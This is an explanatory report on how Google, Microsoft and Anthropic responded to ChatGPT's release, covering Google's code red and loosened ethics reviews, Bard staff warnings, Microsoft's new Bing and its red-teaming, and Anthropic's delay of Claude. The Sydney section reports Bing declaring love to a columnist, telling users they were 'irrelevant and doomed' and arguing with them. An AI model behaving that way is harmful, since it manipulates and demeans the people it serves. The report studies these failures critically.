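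For companies closer to the technology, *Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (2024) found a return of 3.94% around ChatGPT's release and 6.66% around GPT-4's. But it covered only 20 "leading" AI-related companies, and a list drawn up in 2024 is likely to favour those that had done well since the launch. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 major model releases over a later period and found that shares with high exposure to AI still tended to beat the others in the days around each release.

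Mentioning ChatGPT did not reliably raise a company's share price. *A trillion dollars race* (Pietrzak, 2025) searched the filings of about 3,000 US companies from January to May 2023 for the name. According to the summary in Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices*, 59 filings contained it, and only 23 of those moved the share price significantly that day or the next, some of them downwards.

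## Google's "code red"

Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, including the transformer, the type of neural network that all such models use, and had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. But a chatbot could damage Google's search engine, which billions of people trusted, by competing with it or by giving wrong answers in Google's name. On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", a company-wide emergency order to move people and priorities to one threat.

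### Why Google had held LaMDA back

At a Google staff meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether the lack of a rival to ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity", given how long the company had had LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, answered the question, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Newsio (2022).

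They said Google had similar technology but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Dean said Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively. He joked that when a model was uncertain, it might output that elephants lay the largest eggs. He considered accuracy especially important for search-like applications, and bias, toxicity and safety "paramount" for other uses. He also said Google wanted to put these models into products where people would notice them, after using them mostly "under the covers".

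Google was already using language models to improve search. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, Pichai said that two of them, BERT and MUM, had produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of their time. If such a model misinterprets a query, the user gets a slightly worse list of links, whereas a chatbot that does so may state something false. Google could therefore profit from its research without taking the risks of a public chatbot.

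Advertising, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, gave the company another reason to wait. Grant and Metz wrote that Google might be reluctant to replace search with a chatbot because chatbots were poorly suited to showing ads. A page of links has room for paid links, but a user who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on anything. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) described the same conflict the following summer. This motive is plausible, but Grant and Metz presented it only as a possibility. Pichai and Dean did not mention it in CNBC's account of the meeting, though they would have had little reason to volunteer it.

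Google had also been through several public disputes over AI ethics. In 2015, its Photos service tagged a Black programmer and his friend as "gorillas". Google said in 2018 that it had removed all results for that word and two others, without fixing the underlying technology. In December 2020 and February 2021, it pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over research on fairness. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that in the months before Gebru left, the team had also clashed with Waymo, a sister company, over a plan to study whether Waymo's self-driving system detected pedestrians of different skin tones equally well.

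These disputes made another scandal more damaging, but they also weakened the people most likely to object to a release. In Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), more than a dozen current and former employees described the departures as a turning point. Some of those who stayed feared that ethics work would lose them their jobs. Product teams often blamed the company's public commitment to ethics for its slowness, but two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions that included the cloud business and sensitive areas such as biometrics and products for children. If the two employees were right, ethics staff had little formal power to stop LaMDA's release, and senior management was mostly responsible for keeping it from the public.

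### The order

Grant and Metz compared the code red to pulling a fire alarm and quoted an executive who called the response make-or-break for Google's future. Their newspaper had obtained internal memos and audio, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups. Until a conference expected in May, staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments were to help develop and release new AI prototypes and products.

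Li reports in *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* that the new products included tools for creating images, and that Google planned to offer LaMDA to other companies through its cloud service. The published accounts do not give the number of people reassigned or explain whether the trust-and-safety staff were supposed to check the new products or help build them. The risk of the reassignment depends heavily on which role they had.

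Google was still more cautious about access than OpenAI, which had opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up. Google considered limiting its prototypes to 500,000 users.

It is unclear who declared the code red, or on what day. The New York Times attributed it to Pichai in January. He later said he had not used the phrase, but Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny the episode. The order came within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included Dean, had already met less than two weeks after the launch to discuss the company's AI projects. So Dean was explaining Google's caution to staff at about the same time as he was reviewing products for release.

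### The founders and the 20 products

Pichai also asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. They had left their daily roles in 2019 and had not been closely involved with the search engine since. In December 2022, they held several meetings with executives, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search, two people with knowledge of the meetings told The New York Times. The newspaper published its report on 20 January 2023, so some later accounts place the meetings in January.

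The newspaper had also seen a slide presentation of Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot. Many of the products had little to do with chat. They included an image editor, a tool for trying on clothes while shopping, artificial backgrounds for YouTube videos, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and several programs for writing code. Google planned to present some of them at the May conference, along with a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the app it had used for limited demonstrations of LaMDA.

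In the presentation, Google's priorities for the search demonstration were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try to "curb" hateful, dangerous or false output, for instance by blocking certain words, rather than prevent it. This seems to conflict with Dean's comment a few weeks earlier that safety and toxicity were paramount concerns outside search. The presentation named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks.

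The pressure soon spread beyond this list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Google wanted all its services with more than a billion users to include generative AI, which produces text or images, within months. Pichai was working on individual features like a product manager. One employee said the company was "throwing spaghetti at the wall", while others were glad that they could finally build products after years of research. A Google spokesperson, however, said the company had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products internally, and that only people on relevant projects were spending extra time on them.

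### The Green Lane

According to the slide presentation, Google also set up a process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. The company would find ways for AI teams to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in a release.

If a product waits two months for a two-day review, the company can cut most of the delay without weakening the review. Self-review is a bigger change, because a team that wants to launch its product has a reason to be lenient. "Recalibrate" could in principle mean accepting less risk, but Google would not have needed to do that to launch faster. Altman, who was criticising a competitor's response to his own product, wrote on Twitter that the word obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk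 as its models became more powerful.

Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready to launch. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her staff that the new approach might allow a lower score for fairness, the company's term for reducing bias. She said "we might be at 80, 85 percent", and that this might be enough for a launch even though it was well short of 99%. Products still had to score 100% in some categories, such as child safety. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores.

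*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 Washington Post article, also reported that Google had lowered its standards for releasing experimental AI tools to smaller groups and was developing new measures of fairness. After Google launched its later chatbot, Gemini, an anonymous former employee told Fox Business, in *Former Google employee*, that generative AI teams could refuse reviewers' requests to test their products because the two groups had different bosses. This account matches what Bloomberg's sources had said about voluntary reviews, and suggests that the Green Lane sped up a review system that was already fairly weak.

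### Staff warnings about Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 with a promotional video that contained a factual error. On 21 March, it opened Bard to people on a waiting list and called it an experiment.

Google asked employees to try Bard before its March release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave instructions that would cause a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could lead to serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

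Bloomberg published these comments in April 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. The quotations came from screenshots, so there is little doubt that employees wrote them. The comments are less useful for judging how bad Bard was, because Google had asked people to look for problems, and a collection of the worst answers does not show how often Bard gave them. ChatGPT had similar faults, and some people at Google thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

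In March, members of Gennai's team wrote in a formal risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and suitable disclaimers.

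In her reply, she disputed who made the decision but did not deny that her reviewers had advised against the launch. Senior leaders were entitled to disagree with the reviewers, and a waiting list and warnings reduce the harm a faulty product can do. But the leaders who weighed the risks were also responsible for catching up with OpenAI. Employees said these leaders had concluded that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. OpenAI had similarly called ChatGPT a "research preview".

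Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. The workers described a demoralised group that had been told not to get in the way of generative AI. Company-wide job cuts in January had also removed at least three people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programmes. This fits the workers' account, but the cuts affected about 12,000 people, and the team may not have been singled out.

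Some people also defended the code red. One former employee said Google's engineers had previously struggled so much to get access to the company's best models that they often began by experimenting with other firms' models. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager for Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure.

Google later became more willing to accept errors in search, where Dean had been most worried about them. Its AI Overviews, generated answers placed above the links, included advice to eat glue and rocks. Liz Reid, the head of search, then told a staff meeting that Google would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. She said Google would still test extensively and fix faults quickly.

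### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Dean ran Google Brain, where researchers largely followed their own interests. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and had since run it as a separate company, with more centralised management. Pichai wrote that the merger would "accelerate our progress in AI". He put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind.

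Patel's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* linked the merger to ChatGPT's rapid growth and Microsoft's renewed challenge in search. Google might have combined the laboratories eventually, since both were training large models and needed the same expensive chips. But it had kept them apart for nine years and merged them less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, so the competition very probably determined the timing.

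The merger had a longer-lasting effect than most of the products on Google's list. Google DeepMind built Gemini, the family of models that replaced those Google had when ChatGPT came out. The first version, released in December 2023, was not a clear success, and users soon complained about inaccurate images and text. Pichai thinks people did not recognise that Google had caught up until Gemini 2.5, in 2025. By that October, Gemini had 650 million monthly users, and in December Altman declared his own code red (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

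In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis also credited organisational changes with speeding up his laboratory. He is not a neutral judge of a merger that put him in charge, and Google also had more money, its own chips and a large research staff to help it recover.

Google DeepMind also gained a formal role in deciding what to release. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum there that approves new models, with separate reviews for the applications that use them. The same unit therefore builds and approves Google's most advanced models.

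### What Pichai has said since

Pichai has repeatedly said that Google was close to launching a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in October 2025, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. NDTV reported that he also said ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he knew "the window had shifted". He seems to have meant that the public would now accept a chatbot with faults.

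In April 2026, he put the delay at about nine months and gave a more technical explanation. Google had no complete version of LaMDA trained with RLHF, a method OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The version he had seen was much more toxic, and he said Google "couldn't have possibly put it out", so it had restricted LaMDA to a few narrow tasks in AI Test Kitchen. He also thought Google might have missed a signal that OpenAI got from working with GitHub, a service for programmers. OpenAI could see how much each new model improved at writing code, where the gains were more obvious than in ordinary conversation.

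Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. If Pichai's nine months are counted from that launch, Google would otherwise have released its chatbot around the end of August 2023, so the rush brought the release forward by about five months. If "a few months" is more accurate, the rush may have saved very little time. The longer estimate fits better with the reviewers' judgement in March that Bard was not ready. Neither estimate is backed by a launch plan from 2022, and Pichai had an interest in presenting Google as narrowly beaten to a product it had already conceived.

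### Would Hassabis have waited?

Hassabis has been more openly regretful. In a 2025 Guardian interview, reprinted by Fanatical Futurist (2025), he said that if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and "maybe cured cancer". In the same interview, he said that scientific laboratories had technology similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, according to *Google's Hassabis* (Crouse, 2025).

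He expanded on this in April 2026 on the interview programme Huge Conversations. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have worked together on the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he called possibly the most transformative technology in history. They would have made sure they understood each step, in an effort like CERN, the international physics laboratory. This might have taken a decade or two longer, but the public could have benefited from specialised systems like AlphaFold in the meantime. Instead, he said, everyone is locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race".

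The extra decade or two refers to AGI, and Hassabis has not said how long he would have kept chatbots in the laboratory. He also acknowledged that the early releases speed up progress, let people get used to the technology gradually, and put it in the hands of millions of users, which no amount of internal testing can replace. OpenAI gives much the same reasons for its policy of early release.

In an interview a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis had already advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and criticised researchers who did not realise they were handling dangerous material, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Five months after the launch, he was running Google's side of the race. His views seem to have changed little, though. In June 2026, he was still warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories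 and calling for regulation that could keep up (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### Old work and new

Much of Google's first response was work it had already done. Bard initially ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google had shown image generators to rival OpenAI's and had planned to put them into AI Test Kitchen. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, the review council was also discussing products for the May conference. That was too soon for Google to have thought them all up in response.

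Google already had a model, but if Pichai is right about the missing RLHF, it still had to do much of the work that had turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, in less than four months. It also had to add generative AI to search, email and documents, products not designed for it. The staff warnings suggest that Google released Bard before finishing that work.

Gemini, released after the merger, was a new family of models designed from the start to handle images and other material as well as text. Google could not have released it in early 2023 because it did not yet exist. The code red first led Google to release old research sooner, and over the next year or so it led the company to reorganise how it did new research.

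*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026) cites a DeepMind employee who had worked on training models and who said Google neglected agentic coding, in which AI systems carry out programming tasks on their own, while it raced to defend search from ChatGPT. This is one anonymous employee's explanation, given more than three years after the code red, and Google disputes the article's wider claim that low morale has held back its models. But Pichai's remark about GitHub also suggests that Google was slow to see how much it could learn from code.

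## Microsoft's new Bing

Microsoft owns GitHub, so it saw early how well OpenAI's models could write code. Olson writes in *Hello, ChatGPT*, a chapter of *Supremacy*, that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was excited in February 2022 about GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a program. Programmers trying it were already letting it write up to 20% of their code. Nadella and his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, then pressed teams across the company to use OpenAI's models. According to a senior scientist, Nadella also told Microsoft's researchers to stop trying to build such large general models themselves. Microsoft was therefore relying on OpenAI for its most advanced AI when ChatGPT came out, and it had far less to lose in search than Google.

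### The investment

Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 23 January 2023 that Microsoft would invest more in OpenAI. OpenAI (2023) described the investment as "multi-year, multi-billion dollar" and said Microsoft's Azure would remain its only cloud provider. Microsoft did not disclose the amount (DW, *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI*, 2023). The usual figure of $10 billion comes from press reports, and Kahn gave it as a maximum. With the $1 billion announced in 2019 and another $2 billion kept secret until January 2023, it brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion.

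According to documents that Kahn saw, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money, until it had earned back its $13 billion investment. It would then take 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. OpenAI was losing money, so this income might be years away, but search offered a quicker reward.

Google had more than 90% of the world's search market, and Bing had about 3%. Google's search business brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, a rate of about $160 billion a year. If revenue followed market share, each percentage point would be worth about $1.8 billion a year. Even if Bing earned only half as much per search, taking five points from Google would bring Microsoft more than $4 billion a year. Bad answers from a chatbot could embarrass Microsoft, but they would put only a small search business at risk.

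### How the new Bing worked

Microsoft began studying GPT-4 in late summer 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, according to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of its safety work, last updated in April 2023. ChatGPT's success may explain the timing and fanfare of the new Bing's launch, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft started working with GPT-4.

Unlike ChatGPT at its launch, Bing could search the web before answering. It then gave the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and Microsoft's standing instructions, known as the "metaprompt". The model was supposed to base factual answers on the search results and link to them, which Microsoft called grounding. Separate classifiers checked the user's messages and the model's replies for harmful material. If they found any, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to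 ordinary search results.

Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 without these safeguards. Before the public preview, Microsoft's experts red-teamed Bing itself in many rounds, while other testers looked for faults without attacking it.

Microsoft also built an automated test. Company experts wrote outlines of conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a chatbot played the user in simulated chats with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results. Staff revised GPT-4's instructions until its labels largely matched those of human labellers. This let Microsoft test far more conversations than its staff could read.

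As Microsoft described it, this was much more thorough than the two-week sprint before ChatGPT. But the description came two months after Bing's launch, and Microsoft may have added some of the automated testing in response to early failures. Microsoft said it was measuring problems including jailbreaks, harmful content and claims that the sources did not support. These measures would not necessarily catch a chatbot that started an argument with a user or declared its love.

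### The launch on 7 February

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing the day after Google announced Bard. It said the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT", but did not reveal that the model was GPT-4. People could try sample questions and join a waiting list for the full version, which Microsoft planned to extend to millions of users within weeks.

Nadella presented the launch as a challenge to Google. In an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), he called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search, said he hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance", and said he wanted people "to know that we made them dance".

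Some members of the public thus got access to GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name and published the results of its six months of safety work. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The report appeared in June 2023, when such a warning made OpenAI look wise. Altman had still joined Nadella to announce the new Bing, so OpenAI's doubts were evidently not strong enough to stop him from taking part.

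The first errors people noticed were in Microsoft's own demonstration. Olson writes that Bing misstated figures from the clothing retailer Gap's earnings report. Fortune (2023) reported that CNN also found Bing crediting information to sources that did not contain it. These false citations were more serious than a few wrong numbers because Microsoft was relying on links to sources to protect users from invented answers. A link that does not support the answer may make a reader more confident and less likely to check. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during the preview and needed feedback to correct them.

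### Sydney

Sydney was the code name Microsoft had given its chatbot several years earlier. Early users found that Bing sometimes called itself Sydney, argued with them, revealed internal information or used strongly emotional language. The best-known case was a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who had written about OpenAI's rush to launch ChatGPT. Bing told him that it loved him and said, "you're not happily married".

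Microsoft acknowledged the problem before Roose published his column. GeekWire reported that on a Wednesday night the company published a post about the first week of testing, and Roose's account appeared the next morning. The post, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive. But it also said that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone.

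The team suggested two causes. A long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both explanations fit Bing's design. As a conversation grows, Microsoft's standing instructions make up a smaller share of the text the model receives. After fifteen hostile messages, the most likely continuation may be another hostile message.

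On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). After the fifth exchange, users had to start a new conversation with an empty history. Microsoft announced the limits in its update *The new Bing & Edge*, saying that most people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

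The limits ended each chat well before the length at which Microsoft had seen the model go wrong, but they did not make it better at handling long conversations. Fortune (2023) found that Bing also began politely refusing questions it would have answered a week earlier, including technical ones about how it worked. Some users disliked the limits, and Microsoft soon raised them to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft said it wanted to bring back longer chats but was still working out how to do so responsibly.

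### Earlier complaints from India

Users in India had complained about Sydney months before the new Bing launched. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot of that name had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the replies she posted, but noted that they resembled ones Roose and others later received. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Willison (2023) quotes another reply from the same forum discussion, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, in which the chatbot told the user, "You cannot feedback me anything."

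Microsoft was slow to understand the complaints it received. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) reports that another user said the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely", and that a customer service representative on the forum asked whether the complaint was about Bing.

In February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that a year of running Sydney in several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. He later conceded that the team's analysis had missed some complaints. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that the results had helped it develop the new Bing.

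### Did it take a public launch to find the problem?

Microsoft's executives defended the public test much as Leike had defended ChatGPT's. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice-president for consumer marketing, told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). The Bing team made the same argument in its first-week post, saying that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment" and that a few had talked to it for two hours.

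The argument is partly right, because staff testing a search engine are unlikely to spend two hours talking to it about its feelings. The waiting list also did some of what a staged release should do, since Microsoft found the problem and limited the damage before opening Bing to everyone.

Microsoft could have found the Sydney failures without a large launch. They appeared in long conversations, which a few dozen testers could have held if Microsoft had asked them to. A much smaller trial in India had also produced very similar complaints, and Microsoft had 11 weeks to read them before the launch. To find a fault, someone has to recognise a complaint and pass it on, and having more users helps with this only because their screenshots are harder to ignore.

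Microsoft had already released a chatbot on Twitter in 2016 that soon began using racist language, and had taken it offline in less than 24 hours. Matsakis thought missing a few forum posts was forgivable, but executives should have known that chatbots misbehave when users provoke them. She also criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian tests, since transparency was one of its own principles for responsible AI.

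### The joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. It says they used these processes for GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, said Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop a wider release. His account appeared in a New York Times article in June 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald.

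Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. If the article is correct, Shaw was wrong about which model Microsoft used and when it first released GPT-4 to users. The approval he described would also have come after the Indian test, so it would not answer Kokotajlo's charge.

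The claim that Microsoft lacked approval is still less certain than the claim that it used GPT-4. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft may have thought that a limited test did not count as a release. He was not a neutral source, since he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. But he had also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put shares worth about $1.7 million at risk. That makes it more likely that he believed what he said, though the people who told him could have been mistaken.

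The dates make his account plausible. Microsoft had been working with GPT-4 since late summer 2022, and Gupta posted her complaint in November. But Microsoft had been running a chatbot in India for about two years by then, so her post alone does not establish which model she was using.

### Pressure to move fast

In April 2023, The New York Times published part of an internal message from Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft. He wrote that worrying at that moment about things that could be fixed later would be a fatal error. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company with a product tends to win in the long run.

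One executive's message closely matches how Microsoft handled Sydney, although it is not company policy and does not show that anyone skipped a particular test. The company released the chatbot, found the fault and limited the length of conversations ten days after the release. Fixing faults after launch works tolerably well for a rude chatbot, because an engineer can shorten its conversations overnight, but less well for false answers, because a software correction does not reach people who have already believed them.

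The technology newsletter Platformer had reported in March that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers put the company's AI principles into practice. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and Microsoft had already cut it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022. Most of the reduction came before ChatGPT's launch, so the rush that followed can't have caused it. But Microsoft was evidently in a hurry even before ChatGPT became popular. Platformer also reported that, after the reorganisation, a vice-president told the team that Nadella and Scott were pressing staff hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

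Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and that over six years it had increased its staff working on responsible AI there and in its product teams. Brad Smith, the company's president, had also said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the new Bing's possible harms together before its release. Closing the team removed a group whose job was to raise objections while products were still being designed, and a central office that writes rules does not automatically fill that role. The closure does not prove that Microsoft had stopped caring about safety.

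### What Microsoft gained

By October 2023, when Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google, the new Bing had won very little of the search market. Fortune (2023) described it as "a bit player". Nadella later called his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

Microsoft offered a chatbot in Bing six weeks before Google opened Bard to the public, and Microsoft's model was stronger. Bing still did not take a noticeable share of Google's users, which is evidence against Schillace's argument that being first is enough to win. ChatGPT kept its early lead among chatbots, but most people who searched the web were already in the habit of using Google, and Bing was trying to change that.

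## How Anthropic and Meta responded

Google and Microsoft both rushed to release chatbots to the public after ChatGPT's launch, but Anthropic and Meta responded somewhat differently. Anthropic had a working chatbot for months before the launch but had not released it, and afterwards offered it mainly to businesses. Meta released a language model without a chatbot. The model leaked online within a week, and Meta released its successor for free.

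### Why Anthropic kept Claude to itself

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude. Perrigo reports that the team was in awe of it. Dario Amodei, the company's co-founder and chief executive, knew that a release could bring Anthropic fame and a great deal of money, but he worried about the consequences and decided not to release it.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had decided to prioritise using Claude for safety research over offering it to the public. This was part of a wider policy of trying not to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The company generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating what the best models could do. A demonstration can speed up competitors even without technical details, because it shows them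 what is possible and how much people want it.

The same document explains why a company with these worries was building such models. Anthropic believed that some dangers would appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods worked only on large ones. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. If careful companies stayed far behind, they could not study these dangers or methods. Keeping Claude private let Anthropic study a powerful model without showing it to everyone else.

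Amodei emphasized competition more in a podcast interview in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, he said, the race had started, so Anthropic could release its own. He thought the world had "probably" gained a few months and Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

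These explanations are compatible, but both date from after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic looked wise for having foreseen a race. Amodei's estimate of the time gained is plausible as an upper limit. ChatGPT came out six to eight months after Anthropic finished training Claude if training ended in the spring, and three to five months after if it ended in the summer. But launching Claude earlier would have started a race only if the public had noticed it, and the public had paid little attention to BlenderBot.

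Amodei has also compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) quotes him saying he wants to "change the ecosystem" so that companies are not stuck in this position. In 2022, Anthropic was in effect cooperating until another company didn't. This strategy can work when players see each other's moves and know that the other will wait too. But OpenAI did not know that Anthropic was holding back, and it reportedly hurried ChatGPT out because of a rumour that Claude was about to launch. Anthropic's restraint may therefore have gained less time than Amodei thinks.

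### What had changed by March 2023

Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced two versions, the full model and a faster, cheaper one called Claude Instant. Organisations had to request access, and could then use Claude through a chat page or connect it to their own products. Anthropic had already tested it for a few months with partners, including the productivity company Notion, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the question-and-answer site Quora, whose Poe app let ordinary people talk to Claude. The release was much more staged than ChatGPT's. Anthropic said early customers found Claude much less likely to produce harmful answers, but gave no figures.

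Anthropic said it was releasing Claude now because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had shrunk. ChatGPT had already shown people much of what Claude could do, so releasing Claude would reveal less. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day. The Decoder called the timing unfortunate because Anthropic's announcement got a bit lost, but getting less attention suited a company that wanted to avoid fuelling a race.

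Anthropic was also better prepared for customers. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had been investing for several months in the systems needed to run its models and could meet demand, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. It had more money too, from a reported $300 million funding round that Google led in February, according to *Anthropic Unveils Generative AI Chatbot Claude* (2023). Investors who put in that much usually expect a company to start selling a product.

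TechCrunch also reported that Anthropic ran a closed beta test of Claude in "late" 2022, and the exact start date could change this account. If the test started after 30 November, it fits Amodei's story that Anthropic waited for someone else to act first. If it started earlier, Anthropic was already taking steps towards a product before ChatGPT came out, and the rumour inside OpenAI had some basis.

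### The argument that the delay was a costly signal

A careless developer has as much reason as a careful one to say that it cares about safety, so outsiders learn very little from the claim. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, describes how hard it is to make private information credible, a problem that can lead to war in extreme cases. One solution is for the careful company to do something that a careless one would find too expensive to copy.

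In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that Anthropic's delay was a signal of this kind. Toner was still on OpenAI's board at the time.

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to keep its word. The paper describes four ways of sending one:

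- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are expenses the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, such as the cost of continued checks on how a company uses its AI chips.
- **Reducible costs** fall at the start, but the sender may earn them back. A company might spend money on making a model easier to interpret, for example, and later benefit from having done so.

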